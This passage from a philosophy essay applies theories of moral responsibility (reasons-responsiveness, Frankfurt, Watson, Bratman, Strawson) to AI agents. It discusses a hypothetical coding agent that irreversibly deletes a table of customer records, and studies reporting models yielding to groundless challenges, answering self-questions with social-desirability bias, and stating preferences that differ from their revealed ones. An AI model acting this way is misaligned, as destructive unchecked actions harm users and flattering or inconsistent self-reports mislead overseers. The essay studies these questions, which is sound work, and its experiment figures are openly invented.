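The theory requires much less reactivity. The encyclopedia describes a dancer, Matilda, who would stop waltzing for $1,000 or more. If she heard that her mother was badly hurt, she might carry on dancing even while admitting that she ought to stop. She recognises the reason but doesn't act on it, and we blame her because she could see it. Fischer and Ravizza require only one scenario in A because they think reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any.

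Alfred Mele's counterexample is Fred, whose agoraphobia has kept him indoors for ten years, although he would leave if the house were on fire. Fischer and Ravizza's theory implies that Fred is responsible for staying in. Fischer replies that he could accept a stricter condition, with "spheres of responsiveness", on which reacting only to extreme reasons isn't enough. He doesn't say which reasons count as extreme. *An Analysis of Fischer and Ravizza's View of Moderate Reasons-Responsiveness* mentions Coates and Swenson's alternative, on which responsiveness is a matter of degree.

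Todd and Tognazzini's own objection concerns receptivity. Suppose Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can recognise anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but not yours. If his pattern of recognition counts as understandable, the theory makes him responsible for slapping you, though he couldn't see the reason not to. If the pattern doesn't count, he also isn't responsible for slapping Jessica, whose pain he can recognise as a reason not to. Todd and Tognazzini think the theory should also require that the agent be able to recognise the reason actually present. This is a sensible addition for AI agents, which can do well across a wide range of cases and still be unable to recognise the reason in the case at hand.

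### Varying the reasons

We can base an experiment on the theory. Suppose the coding agent normally deletes a table at once when someone asks it to clear out unused tables. An experimenter writes ten versions of the task, each with one added fact that is a sufficient reason not to delete the table at once. In one version, the table contains the addresses of customers who are owed refunds; in another, the accounts department needs it at the end of the quarter. The agent's instructions, tools and saved notes stay the same. The experimenter also switches off the engineer's rule, for the same reason that we imagined the case without Garcia.

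She records whether the agent mentions the fact as a reason for caution, and whether it makes a backup or leaves the table alone. She then writes ten pairs of tasks that give the same reasons in different words, and ten tasks in which the table is a scratch copy that nobody needs. All the results here are invented.

| What the experimenter does | Result | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a reason for caution | Agent recognises it in 9 of 10 cases | Receptivity |
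| Adds the same reasons | Agent acts cautiously in 6 of 10 cases | Reactivity |
| Changes only the wording | Agent's choice changes in 4 of 10 pairs | Whether the agent acts for the reason |
| Uses a table nobody needs | Agent acts cautiously in 1 of 10 cases | How cautious it is without a reason |

Receptivity depends on which reasons the agent recognises as well as how many, so recognising nine out of ten may not be enough. If the agent saw the danger of losing 5,000 addresses but not of losing 6,000, it would be like the ticket buyer. If the reason it missed was the only moral one on the list, the experimenter would need to try other moral reasons before calling the agent moderately responsive.

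The six cautious choices are more than enough for Fischer and Ravizza, who require only one made for the right reason. They would also satisfy many people who share Mele's worry, since the reasons were ordinary and not as extreme as a burning house. The choices would be much weaker evidence that the agent responds to reasons if it had been just as cautious with scratch copies. But ten cases give only a rough estimate of how often the agent is cautious, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 88%.

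If the agent recognised the reason in all six of those cases, it also recognised the reason in three others but deleted the table anyway. We might call this weakness or callousness in a person, but in a language model the written deliberation may have had little influence on the command that followed. *Against Coercion* (2026) observes that a language model can produce deep rational analysis in text while remaining entirely passive in execution. A high score for recognising reasons is therefore weak evidence of control unless the agent also scores reasonably well for acting on them.

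The four changes after rewording are the most worrying result. Adding a reason also adds words, so some of the six cautious choices may have been responses to the wording rather than the reason. The experimenter can check this by phrasing each reason in several ways and counting it only if the agent is cautious in nearly all of them. She should also repeat the tasks with the same text, because random sampling alone may explain some of the changes, and give them to people, whose choices are also sensitive to wording.

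Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the agent could have acted on the reason it ignored. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics find it odd that Fischer and Ravizza use a wrongdoer's reactions to other reasons to establish her control. If determinism is true, she ignores the actual reason again in the nearest scenarios where she faces it. A saved agent also ignores the reason again when a developer reruns it. Whether this excuses the agent depends on whether one accepts that an agent that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any.

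### The model, the persona and the tools

All these scenarios must involve the same mechanism, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says Fischer and Ravizza have no principled way to tell one mechanism from another. The problem is worse for a language model agent, because the mechanism could be the model, the persona that a developer's instructions give it, or the whole agent with its tools.

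If the mechanism is the model, the experimenter may change the instructions as much as she likes. She might tell the agent to put speed above everything else in one run and to protect data above all in another. The model would then probably be somewhat sensitive to almost any reason, but she wouldn't learn much about the agent that deleted the table, because that agent's particular instructions may have made it ignore the risk.

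The philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji makes the more specific proposal of holding fixed the desire that leads to the action and the agent's evaluative scheme, roughly its standards for judging what to do. In an AI agent, the developer's instructions help set those standards, so the persona seems a better candidate than the model alone. But tools matter too, because an agent that can open a table may discover that it contains customer records, while an agent with the same model and instructions that sees only the table's name can't.

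Some philosophers prefer not to appeal to mechanisms. Carl Ginet suggests asking whether the agent, as it actually was at the time, was responsive to reasons. Fischer likes the idea but worries that it requires defining "the agent as it actually was". Carolina Sartorio thinks the actual causes of an act are enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she counts absences among them, so one cause of Zappa's playing the banjo is that Hendrix didn't ask for the guitar.

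It makes most sense for an experiment to copy the agent that made the original choice, with the same model, instructions, tools, notes and settings, and to vary only the facts of the task. The experimenter should leave out a safeguard that did nothing at the time and keep one that helped produce the action. A developer who later changes the model or its instructions would need to repeat the test. The random draw of tokens can stay as it was. Fischer believes responsibility is compatible with both determinism and indeterminism, a view he calls "supercompatibilism".

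### Porter's experiment with four models

In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) looked for reasons-responsiveness in four language models: OpenAI's ChatGPT-4 and o1-preview, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus. Each model had to decide whether a self-driving car should kill two pedestrians or its single passenger, and rate both outcomes from −100 to +100. Porter set the temperature to zero so that random sampling would not affect the results.

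All four models chose to sacrifice the passenger. When Porter made the passenger the model's own mother, all four chose to kill the pedestrians instead. Porter then increased the number of pedestrians until the model would sacrifice its mother, and repeated the test with friends watching and pleading.

| Model | Pedestrians needed | Pedestrians needed when friends plead |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 8 | 10 |
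| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 | 500 |
| o1-preview | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Opus | 5 | 30 |

Finally, Porter asked the models to review their decisions for inconsistencies. All four found some, three disagreed with earlier decisions, and two proposed changes to their moral framework. Porter concludes that the models show key features of compatibilist free will.

The number of lives at stake is a moral reason, and the models' answers depended on it, which is some evidence of receptivity. But the table of results gives only a tipping point for each model. To rule out a pattern like the ticket buyer's, we would also need to know whether the choice stayed the same with more pedestrians than that.

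The larger problem is that Porter's hypothesis would fail only if the decisions stayed the same, so almost any change in the answers would have supported it. Porter counted the models as responding to reasons when they changed their tipping points after friends pleaded, and also when they later said that this social pressure had influenced them unduly. An experiment of this kind needs to settle in advance which changes in the scenario count as reasons. Porter's procedure also never rewords the scenario while keeping the reasons the same.

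The experiment also has smaller problems. Option A sacrifices the passenger in the method section but kills the pedestrians in the results, and some ratings, such as −175, fall outside the scale. The scenario was fictional, so Porter measured what the models said about it, not what they did. Asking a model to look for inconsistencies also encourages it to find some, especially since models often give way to groundless challenges. The experiment therefore supports a modest claim about receptivity and hardly any claim about reactivity.

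### How much responsiveness is enough?

*Against Coercion* is more optimistic, claiming that current language models arguably already show some reasons-responsiveness and that the weak kind is sufficient. It argues that a model couldn't handle demanding conversations without keeping track of what its users want, and that if it can respond to their reasons, it can presumably respond to its own. Fischer and Ravizza would agree that weak responsiveness is sufficient if "weak" means only that an agent needn't be perfectly rational. But they abandoned weak responsiveness in the technical sense because an agent can react sanely to one reason even if the rest of its pattern of reactions is insane. And a model can respond to a user's reasons without having any of its own, just as an interpreter can convey a customer's complaint without sharing it.

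*The Specification Trap* (2025) accepts guidance control as a standard for AI but argues that a system can merely appear to meet it. If all of a system's responsiveness comes from training against a frozen reward signal (a scoring rule that never changes), the paper argues, the system behaves as if it responds to reasons but lacks the process that makes such responses genuine. However, moderate responsiveness concerns what a mechanism would do if the reasons changed, while the mechanism's origin matters to ownership. The objection is stronger as a prediction that such a system will fail when it meets reasons its training never rewarded it for responding to. An experimenter could test this by including such reasons among her ten.

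In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) rejects the whole approach and denies that reasons guide a language model's outputs at all. Good results on the reasons-variation test would be some evidence against that claim, but Keshet would still say that the model lacks intentions and commitments of its own.

### Keeping a person responsible

Fischer and Ravizza's theory has also inspired a framework for keeping responsibility with people. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, traces the idea of "meaningful human control" to the debate over autonomous weapons, where a person nominally in charge is little help if the machine acts too fast for anyone to intervene. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed the idea into a philosophical theory in 2018.

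Their theory has two conditions. "Tracking" adapts reasons-responsiveness and requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons. A self-driving car, for example, should respond to its passenger's wish to get home in time for a football match, but also to the passenger's safety and the traffic laws. "Tracing" adapts ownership and requires at least one person to understand what the system can do and appreciate her own moral responsibility for its behaviour. The system includes both the machine and the people and institutions around it.

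For Fischer and Ravizza, responsiveness helps to make the responsive agent responsible, while in meaningful human control it helps to make the machine something a person can properly answer for. Kozlovski discusses the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. A company can't satisfy the tracing condition just by naming the safety driver as responsible. She would also need suitable training and a realistic chance of acting on that responsibility.

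Kozlovski points out that reasons don't always favour a single action, which affects how we should interpret the coding agent's four changes of mind. If making a backup would take hours and the table is only slightly useful, it may be equally reasonable to back it up or to delete it, so it doesn't matter much if rewording changes the agent's choice. That change matters a great deal if the table contains the only copy of the customer records. The experimenter should therefore count these cases separately.

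### Did the agent control the deletion?

When the agent deleted the customer table, there was a sufficient reason not to, and the agent didn't recognise it. If it could have opened the table and usually does so in similar tasks, its mechanism was probably receptive to that reason but failed this time. If it had no way to see what was in the table, it was in Tony's position, and we shouldn't blame it for the deletion, however well it does in other cases. The company that let it delete tables it couldn't inspect would then bear much of the responsibility.

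The later backup is better evidence of guidance control if the agent made it because a deletion had already destroyed something valuable. With the invented results, there is a fair case that the agent is moderately responsive to reasons, since it recognised nine out of ten and was much more cautious when it had a reason to be. But rewording changed its choice in four out of ten pairs, so we couldn't yet say with confidence that this particular backup was a response to the loss. We could if the agent kept making backups across different wordings but didn't back up scratch copies. It would then meet the responsiveness condition for guidance control, and the remaining condition would be that the mechanism is its own.

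## Whether a trained system's motives can be its own

Fischer and Ravizza's remaining condition for guidance control is that the mechanism behind an action must be the agent's own. Suppose a hypnotist turns a careless clerk into a scrupulous one overnight. The clerk may now respond to every reason for checking the accounts, but we might doubt that the care he takes is his own. The same doubt arises about everything a language model does, because its dispositions come from a training process that a company designed. On structural accounts, ownership depends only on how an agent's motives fit together when it acts, while on historical accounts it also depends on where the motives came from.

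### Three addicts

Harry Frankfurt gives the best-known structural account in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Someone who wants to take a drug has a first-order desire. A second-order volition is a person's desire to be moved to act by a particular desire.

Frankfurt imagines three addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to abstain. When he takes the drug, he can truthfully say that a force other than his own moved him. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to renew the craving if it faded. His will isn't free, because the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to. But Frankfurt thinks he takes the drug freely, and may be morally responsible for taking it, because he has made this will his own. The third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't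 care which of his desires moves him.

A wanton can reason well about how to get what he wants, so a coding agent that compares five ways of clearing out a database may be a wanton too. To have a second-order volition, it might need a tendency to finish quickly, a tendency to protect data, and a preference for acting on the second when they conflict. It wouldn't have to think about this preference every time it acted. Frankfurt points out that some people who want to be kind are kind without forethought or struggle.

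The example of the willing addict suggests a test. Suppose an agent's memory file contains a note about making backups. An experimenter deletes the note but leaves a record of the deletion where the agent will find it. If the agent restores the note without being asked, that is some evidence that it prefers to act cautiously. The experimenter should also delete an unimportant note, such as one about date formats, because an agent that restores every missing note may just be keeping its file complete.

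### Watson's objection

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asks why a second-order volition should have any special authority, since it is just another desire in the conflict. A person could be a wanton about his second-order desires, and the same problem arises at every higher level. Frankfurt had already replied that when someone commits himself decisively to a desire, no further question remains. Watson finds this arbitrary, because refusing to go on asking doesn't explain what makes that desire more truly the person's own than the desires competing with it.

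Watson distinguishes between desiring something and valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet but see nothing good in doing so. A person's values are roughly the principles and ends that he would say make up a good and defensible life, if he were calm and not deceiving himself. He acts unfreely when his values do not control his motives. Watson adds that people usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires should move them to act.

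On this view, reflection in an AI system would be a judgement about the task, for example that keeping the customer records recoverable is worth an hour's delay. Such judgements are easy to find in a transcript, but Watson doesn't think stating a value is enough to hold it. If someone is never inclined to act on a supposed value, we have reason to deny that they hold it, so an agent that praised backups in every session but never made one wouldn't value them.

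Expressing a motive in moral language doesn't show that it is one's own either. Watson describes a person who learned as a child to avoid divorce in all cases and still feels the aversion, although he sees no justification for staying married. He may say that divorce is wicked and feel guilty about wanting one, but his aversion comes from his upbringing, not his present judgement. Training could likewise leave a model with an aversion to deleting things, and with moral language to express it, even when the model judges that it should delete something.

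### Lasting plans and policies

According to a review of Michael Bratman's essay collection *Structures of Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bratman agrees with Watson that a hierarchy made only of desires can't explain what an agent really wants. He adds what he calls self-governing policies, which are general plans about how much weight to give considerations when deciding what to do. These policies have a special claim to be the agent's own because they help make her the same agent over time.

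In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) explains that plans settle questions, pose new problems about means and rule out options that don't fit. A plan for today also typically refers back to yesterday's plans and ahead to tomorrow's. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, Bratman (2000) counts planning among the core features of human agency, along with reflection on one's motives and the sense of oneself as an agent who persists.

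Two of Bratman's examples bear on AI agents. In the first, Ulysses has himself tied to the mast so that he can't follow the sirens. He successfully manages his future behaviour, but he isn't governing himself while the ropes hold him. The engineer's rule that blocks deletions works like the ropes, even if the agent asked for it. The second example is Jean-Paul Sartre's young man, who must choose between staying with his mother and fighting for the Free French. Suppose neither option outweighs the other, and he decides to stay but later decides to fight. He may govern himself at each moment, but he does so less over time than if he had kept to his plan. An agent that wavers between caution and speed from one session to the next has the same problem.

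Suppose the agent writes in its memory file: "Give recoverability more weight than speed, because I lost the customer table in March." This note resembles a self-governing policy because it lasts, concerns how much weight to give a consideration, and links an earlier action to later ones. A model's fixed weights don't provide such links by themselves. They may make it reliably prefer caution in every new session, but none of its choices need refer to any other. If someone copies the note into a different agent's file, "I lost the customer table" is no longer true.

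A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a difficulty for the theory. A man with a policy of giving no weight to his desire for revenge could still reason from the thought that revenge is justified, without mentioning his desire, and it isn't clear that the policy would stop him. A note telling an agent to ignore its urge to finish quickly might fail in the same way if the agent reasons that the customer deserves a quick result.

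### "Do you endorse your values?"

The simplest way to look for reflection in a system is to ask it about its values. *On the incoherence of pure self-creation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces an exchange with Claude about a document describing the character its training was meant to produce. Claude wrote that its values seemed to match the document, but that it couldn't tell whether training had also produced its endorsement of them. The post's author suggested that a mind can be autonomous if its values are coherent, guide its behaviour as it would like and hold up when it reflects on them, wherever they came from. Claude replied that this helped.

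The exchange is thoughtful, but *On the incoherence of pure self-creation* also expresses the hope that future models trained on it will take comfort from compatibilism. If those models said they did, we would expect training on the exchange to be the reason. A developer can reward a model for endorsing its values in conversation without making them guide its other behaviour, so we would see much the same words whether or not the values guided that behaviour. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) also reports that models answering questionnaires about themselves show social desirability bias, a tendency to give the answers that look best.

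People's answers to such questions also have causes, such as parents rewarding children for endorsing the right values. We trust a person's answer more when her conduct agrees with it. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this idea to models by comparing the principle a model claims to follow with the one that seems to govern its choices in detailed scenarios. The study excluded Claude from that comparison because its answers about its principles were too neutral. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), research that directly compares models' stated and revealed preferences has found that they differ substantially.

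### Do a model's preferences hold together?

Preferences that contradict each other at every turn could hardly make up a set of values or a lasting policy. To find out how coherent models are, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 of them pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers swapped the order of the options and repeated the questions, then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability that the language model prefers x to y is then

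P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 2, y has one of 1 and each variance is 0.5 (made-up figures), the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues sampled the answers independently, so the models couldn't have stayed consistent by remembering earlier answers. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

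Another of their experiments comes close to testing for second-order desires. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and measured how much the model liked those futures. Larger models tended to dislike reversals of their strongest preferences more than smaller models did. This is a preference about preferences, but it falls short of a second-order volition, which concerns the desire that moves an agent to act. Mazeika and colleagues say that the result doesn't show models actively resisting changes to their values.

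Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) object in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that earlier robustness checks varied superficial things, such as the wording or the order of the options, but not the task. They gave five models similar choices, either with no further task or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and collected over 1.2 million decisions.

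In one study, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, including which had the better "vibes" and which had the higher life expectancy. The researchers compared every pair of contexts for each model and trait, which gave 300 comparisons. Preferences differed significantly in 37% of these, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6's preferences differed in 33 of its 60 comparisons, and those of Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, differed in 15. In another study, with 50 outcomes, the broad order of different categories held when the context changed. But exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region count as much as one life in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size would change a rate of ten lives to one into about four to one or 25 to one.

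Trhlik and colleagues conclude that these preferences belong to a model in a context, not to the model itself. But a human ghostwriter would also express different opinions in a school essay and a video script without changing her own. The script also required the model to speak as the video's presenter. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much of the shift was a change in the model's own priorities, if it has any, and how much was skill at writing for other people.

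*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) treats a model's values as a probability distribution that varies with the context and the course of its reasoning, though it still distinguishes an underlying core from the values the model expresses. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) adds that results from standard value tests may not carry over to other applications.

This conflicts with Watson's account less than it may seem to. He allows that a desire, or a condition such as drunkenness, can temporarily change what someone judges to be good, which makes it hard to identify that person's values. But he is also inclined to think that an agent whose standpoint is severely split has no standpoint at all. The evidence suggests that models have some stable broad priorities but much less stable trade-offs. The coding agent might therefore always prefer to keep customer records, but accept a longer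 or shorter delay to protect them depending on its instructions.

Even perfect coherence wouldn't make a preference the agent's own. An addict who ranked all his cravings without cycles could still be what Frankfurt calls a wanton, someone who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

### Taking responsibility

An agent's motives may have the right structure but a disturbing history. In his introduction to the collection *Free Will* (1982), Watson asks whether the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, who are conditioned to be content with their lives, might have effective second-order volitions. He admits that his own account faces the same problem. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019) gives the example of Beth, who wants to study, and wants to want to, only because somebody manipulated her. She meets Frankfurt's conditions but doesn't seem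 responsible. Some compatibilists accept that she is responsible, while others add a condition about the agent's past.

Fischer and Ravizza add such a condition. On their account, a mechanism becomes the agent's own when she takes responsibility for it, and this has three parts:

1. She sees herself as an agent whose choices affect the world.
2. She accepts that she is a fair target of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude because of how she uses this power.
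3. She bases these views of herself on her evidence in an appropriate way.

Children typically come to see themselves this way as parents and others respond to what they do. They don't need to take responsibility for each motive in a special act. Once someone has taken responsibility for acting from ordinary deliberation, later actions that come from it are also hers. The third part is meant to exclude a person whose manipulator implanted both her new motives and the belief that she is responsible.

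A coding agent could have good evidence for the first part, because its context shows that its commands change files. The second and third parts are harder to meet. If a developer trained the model to write "I take full responsibility" after every mistake, the words wouldn't show that it had learned from people's responses that blaming it was fair. The agent would need a history of such responses that shaped its view of itself, and one that starts every session afresh has little history, though a memory file could preserve some of it.

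Critics object that on this account, people might escape responsibility by changing their minds about philosophy. Someone who became convinced that nobody deserves blame would no longer regard himself as a fair target for it, yet he would still seem responsible if he robbed a bank. So a model's denial that it is answerable doesn't settle the matter either.

### Ernie and Professor Plum

Incompatibilists use manipulation against compatibilism itself. In Alfred Mele's zygote argument, a goddess called Diana creates a zygote in a woman named Mary. Diana wants a certain event to occur thirty years later. She knows the complete state of her deterministic universe and its laws, and from these she works out that the zygote will develop into Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie grows into a healthy adult with excellent self-control, deliberates well and acts as Diana planned. The argument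 then runs:

1. Ernie doesn't act freely, because of how Diana produced his zygote.
2. As far as free action is concerned, there is no significant difference between how Ernie's zygote came to exist and how an ordinary zygote comes to exist in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe acts freely.

Mele himself is neutral about the first premise. Cova, in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, argues that ordinary people's intuitions about such cases don't support the argument. Schlosser, in *Manipulation and the zygote argument*, rejects the second premise. Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, considers four ways of understanding the argument and finds that none of them threatens compatibilism.

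Derk Pereboom argues for the incompatibilist's conclusion through a series of four cases. In each, Professor Plum kills a woman named White for selfish reasons and meets the usual compatibilist conditions. In Case 1, neuroscientists manipulate his brain from moment to moment so that he reasons selfishly. In Case 2, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time. In Case 3, his family and community gave him this character through strict training when he was too young to resist. Case 4 is an ordinary case in which determinism is true and nobody manipulated him. Pereboom thinks Plum plainly isn't responsible in Case 1 and sees no relevant difference between each case and the next, so he concludes that Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either.

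Compatibilists who require the right sort of history may say that Plum never took responsibility for the mechanism in the first two cases. Others start from Case 4 and argue that if an ordinary selfish murderer is responsible, and nothing relevant changes between the cases, then Plum is responsible in all of them. They must then accept that he is responsible even in Case 1.

Hallman (2023) applies the zygote argument to machines. She argues that an AI wouldn't have free will and isn't relevantly different from a human, so humans wouldn't have free will either if determinism is true. A compatibilist could accept the comparison but argue that since humans are free, a machine could be too.

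### Is training manipulation?

We can compare language models to the agents in Pereboom's cases. A developer who puts instructions into every prompt resembles the neuroscientists of Case 1, although the model, unlike Plum, may resist an instruction. Training resembles Case 2, because the developer chooses a character and rewards the outputs that fit it. She can measure the result and train again until she is satisfied. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, directly altered a model's preferences to match those of a simulated assembly of American citizens. The change reduced the model's political bias and carried over to new scenarios.

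But training also resembles Case 3, and so does any upbringing. Parents decide that a child should be honest and hard-working long before she can agree to it, and they reward her when she is. The child also picks up values from neighbours and television that nobody chose for her. A language model likewise learns first from text that people mostly wrote for other purposes. Mazeika and colleagues found that models from different companies have more similar preferences as they get larger, and suspect that overlapping training data causes this. They also inferred from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Probably nobody at OpenAI intended that ratio. Unlike Diana, developers don't know exactly what values training will produce.

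But an unintended preference is no more the model's own than an intended one. If GPT-4o acquired its ratio by accident, it had no more say than if an engineer had set it deliberately. *On the incoherence of pure self-creation* makes the same point about people, who had no control over their starting values whether natural selection or a designer produced them. So the designer's intention can't by itself prevent a motive from being the system's own. It matters more to our judgement of the designer. *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales, 2024), for example, objects on grounds of autonomy to creating advanced AI systems that willingly serve people.

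Training and upbringing may differ more in their results than in their origins. A growing child can try out her parents' values, argue with them, and keep some and drop others, and the experience changes her. A deployed model can criticise its training in a conversation, but the criticism usually lasts only if it is saved in something like a memory file. Retraining an agent that already has settled priorities raises a further worry. Unlike the first round of training, it overrules an existing agent, much as Beth's manipulator interfered with a person who already existed.

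Frankfurt would say that none of this history matters to ownership. He thinks it is coherent for someone else to be responsible for a person's having a free will. Suppose somebody deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict. Frankfurt thinks that both may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, though neither is solely responsible. He compares them to two people who flick different switches at the same instant, when either switch alone would have turned on the light. Cyr's *Carving a Life from Legacy* defends Frankfurt's account against manipulation cases using science fiction, including Isaac Asimov's robot story "The Bicentennial Man".

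The reply has an advantage when applied to AI, because a company couldn't escape blame by proving that its product's motives were the product's own. The company and the product could both be fully responsible, if the product met the other conditions for responsibility. The reply is much less appealing in a case like Beth's on the morning after the manipulation, before she has had a chance to live with her new desires. But the case for treating her differently rests on what she lost, so it doesn't show that a mind that began with the values its makers chose could never come to own them.

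### Whose caution is it?

If the engineer's rule produced the second backup, the caution was the engineer's on all of these accounts. If the record in the context produced it, the agent may have judged that the data was worth protecting and acted on that judgement, as Watson requires. The invented test results support this only weakly, because the agent sometimes ignored reasons for caution that it had recognised. The agent also said that it should have made a backup, but that is a judgement about an action and doesn't show a second-order volition, so Frankfurt could still regard the agent as a wanton.

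The case for ownership would be strongest if the agent saved a note telling itself to be cautious, followed it when a user pressed for speed, and restored it after someone deleted it. Frankfurt and Bratman would then have good reason to call the caution the agent's own. If a user wrote the note, the agent could still make the policy its own by relying on it and defending it, much as people adopt advice from friends. Retraining could also give the agent the same caution. Frankfurt wouldn't object to that origin, but for the caution to be the agent's own, the agent would still need to want it to guide its actions.

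The example shows none of this, so we can say at most that the agent has a cautious disposition, which may or may not be its own. Fischer and Ravizza would also ask whether the agent had learned from people's responses to its earlier actions to see itself as answerable for them, and one deleted table and one apology are too little history to show that.

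## Commitment to norms and answering for errors

Fischer and Ravizza require a responsible agent to see itself as a fair target of resentment and gratitude. The British philosopher Peter Strawson made these attitudes central to the debate about free will with his lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1963). He begins with how much we care about other people's attitudes towards us. If someone treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but you won't resent it in the same way. You will be grateful for a favour somebody meant to do you, but not for a benefit that was only a side effect of his plans.

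Strawson calls these responses reactive attitudes. Indignation is resentment on someone else's behalf, and guilt, remorse and the sense of obligation are the corresponding attitudes towards oneself. He thinks they all have the same roots, so anyone who had one group without a trace of the others would be "a moral idiot or a saint". So a person who says she regrets a mistake is speaking as someone whom others could properly resent, as well as predicting that she will act differently next time.

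### Excusing an act and exempting an agent

Strawson divides the pleas that soften resentment into two groups. One includes "he didn't know", "he was pushed" and "they left him no alternative". These pleas give us reason not to resent a particular injury, but we go on treating the person as a fully responsible agent. The other includes "he's only a child" and "that's purely compulsive behaviour". If we accept one of these, we take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, and see the person as someone to manage, treat or train. We may pity or fear him, and even negotiate with him, but we can only pretend to quarrel or reason with him.

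People could offer either sort of plea for the coding agent that deleted the customer table. "It couldn't open the table" would excuse the deletion but leave open whether we may blame the agent for other things. "It's only a language model" would exempt it from blame altogether, and its apology would then make little sense as a request for forgiveness. According to Strawson, someone who asks for forgiveness partly admits that others might properly resent the attitude they showed, and partly renounces that attitude for the future. His view also exempts anyone wholly incapable of guilt and remorse, which implies that if an AI agent has only the words of regret, we should manage it rather than blame it.

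Neither sort of plea depends on determinism. If determinism is true, it is true of children and adults alike, so it can't be the reason we exempt only the children. Determinism also couldn't imply that everyone who causes harm does so unknowingly, or that everybody is abnormal. Strawson adds that we could hardly give up the reactive attitudes towards one another, whatever theory we came to believe.

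That last point doesn't apply to machines, since people already use software without resenting it. Strawson's remarks about children are more useful. Parents treat a young child partly as someone to train and partly as someone who can answer for what she does, and the balance shifts as she grows up. With a language model agent, the balance can't shift unless something persists from one session to the next.

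### Commitments and dispositions

Strawson says more about how we respond to responsible agents than about what makes an agent answerable. Akeel Bilgrami (2010) takes up the second question in *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment* by distinguishing commitments from dispositions. A disposition is an urge or tendency, such as a smoker's craving for a cigarette. A commitment concerns what one ought to do or think. If I believe there is a table in front of me, I am committed to believing that I will hurt myself if I run into it, even if the thought hasn't occurred to me.

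We would doubt that a man had a disposition to help strangers if he never helped one when he had the chance. But he could be committed to helping strangers and still fail repeatedly. Bilgrami requires only that, if the man became aware of his failures, he would be prepared to accept criticism and try to do better, perhaps by cultivating better habits. We therefore identify a committed agent by how it responds to failure, since a spotless record might come from a disposition alone.

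Bilgrami explains sincerity in the same way. Suppose a woman says she believes she is healthy, but her friends can see that she is anxious about her health. If she would accept criticism for not living up to her stated belief and would try to live up to it, she holds it as a commitment, alongside a hidden belief that she is ill. Bilgrami thinks nothing else could show that her statement is sincere. By this standard, the coding agent's "I should have made a backup" is sincere if the agent is prepared to accept criticism and do better. We have to look at how it behaves afterwards to find out whether it is.

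Bilgrami also argues that people must know their own commitments, because nobody can try to live up to a commitment she doesn't know she has. In a published comment on Bilgrami, the philosopher Calvin Normore is less sure, because he says he seems to have commitments to his family that he never undertook, and others that he undertook but doesn't acknowledge. If Normore is right, an AI agent's avowing or denying commitments wouldn't settle whether it has them.

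Bilgrami denies that commitments are just dispositions, because someone who knows she is disposed to do something can still sensibly ask whether she ought to. This poses a difficulty for anyone who wants to build a committed agent, because engineers can only build and measure what a system does or tends to do.

### The best use of limited resources

To get round this problem, the philosopher Brendan Fleig-Goldstein (2026) claims in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* that an agent has a commitment if and only if it shows a certain pattern of behaviour. This lets us use the pattern to detect the commitment without claiming that the commitment is nothing more than the pattern. Similarly, a recall test can show that someone has a good memory without telling us how the brain stores memories.

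The pattern depends on the idea of resource-rationality. Icard's *Resource Rationality* describes an approach that bases rational choice on the best use of finite resources such as time and memory, whereas ordinary theories of rational choice ask which decision is best and often ignore the resources needed to work that out. *Resource-rational analysis* applies the idea to human thinking. For Fleig-Goldstein, a strategy is resource-rational relative to a goal, an environment and a set of constraints if no other strategy available under those constraints would achieve the goal better.

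Suppose the coding agent has to decide which of 20 tables are still in use. A thorough check takes three minutes per table and is right 95% of the time. A quick check takes one minute and is right 80% of the time. If the agent runs out of time, it guesses and is right half the time. Let N be the number of tables, T the minutes available, c the minutes per check and a the accuracy of the check. Then

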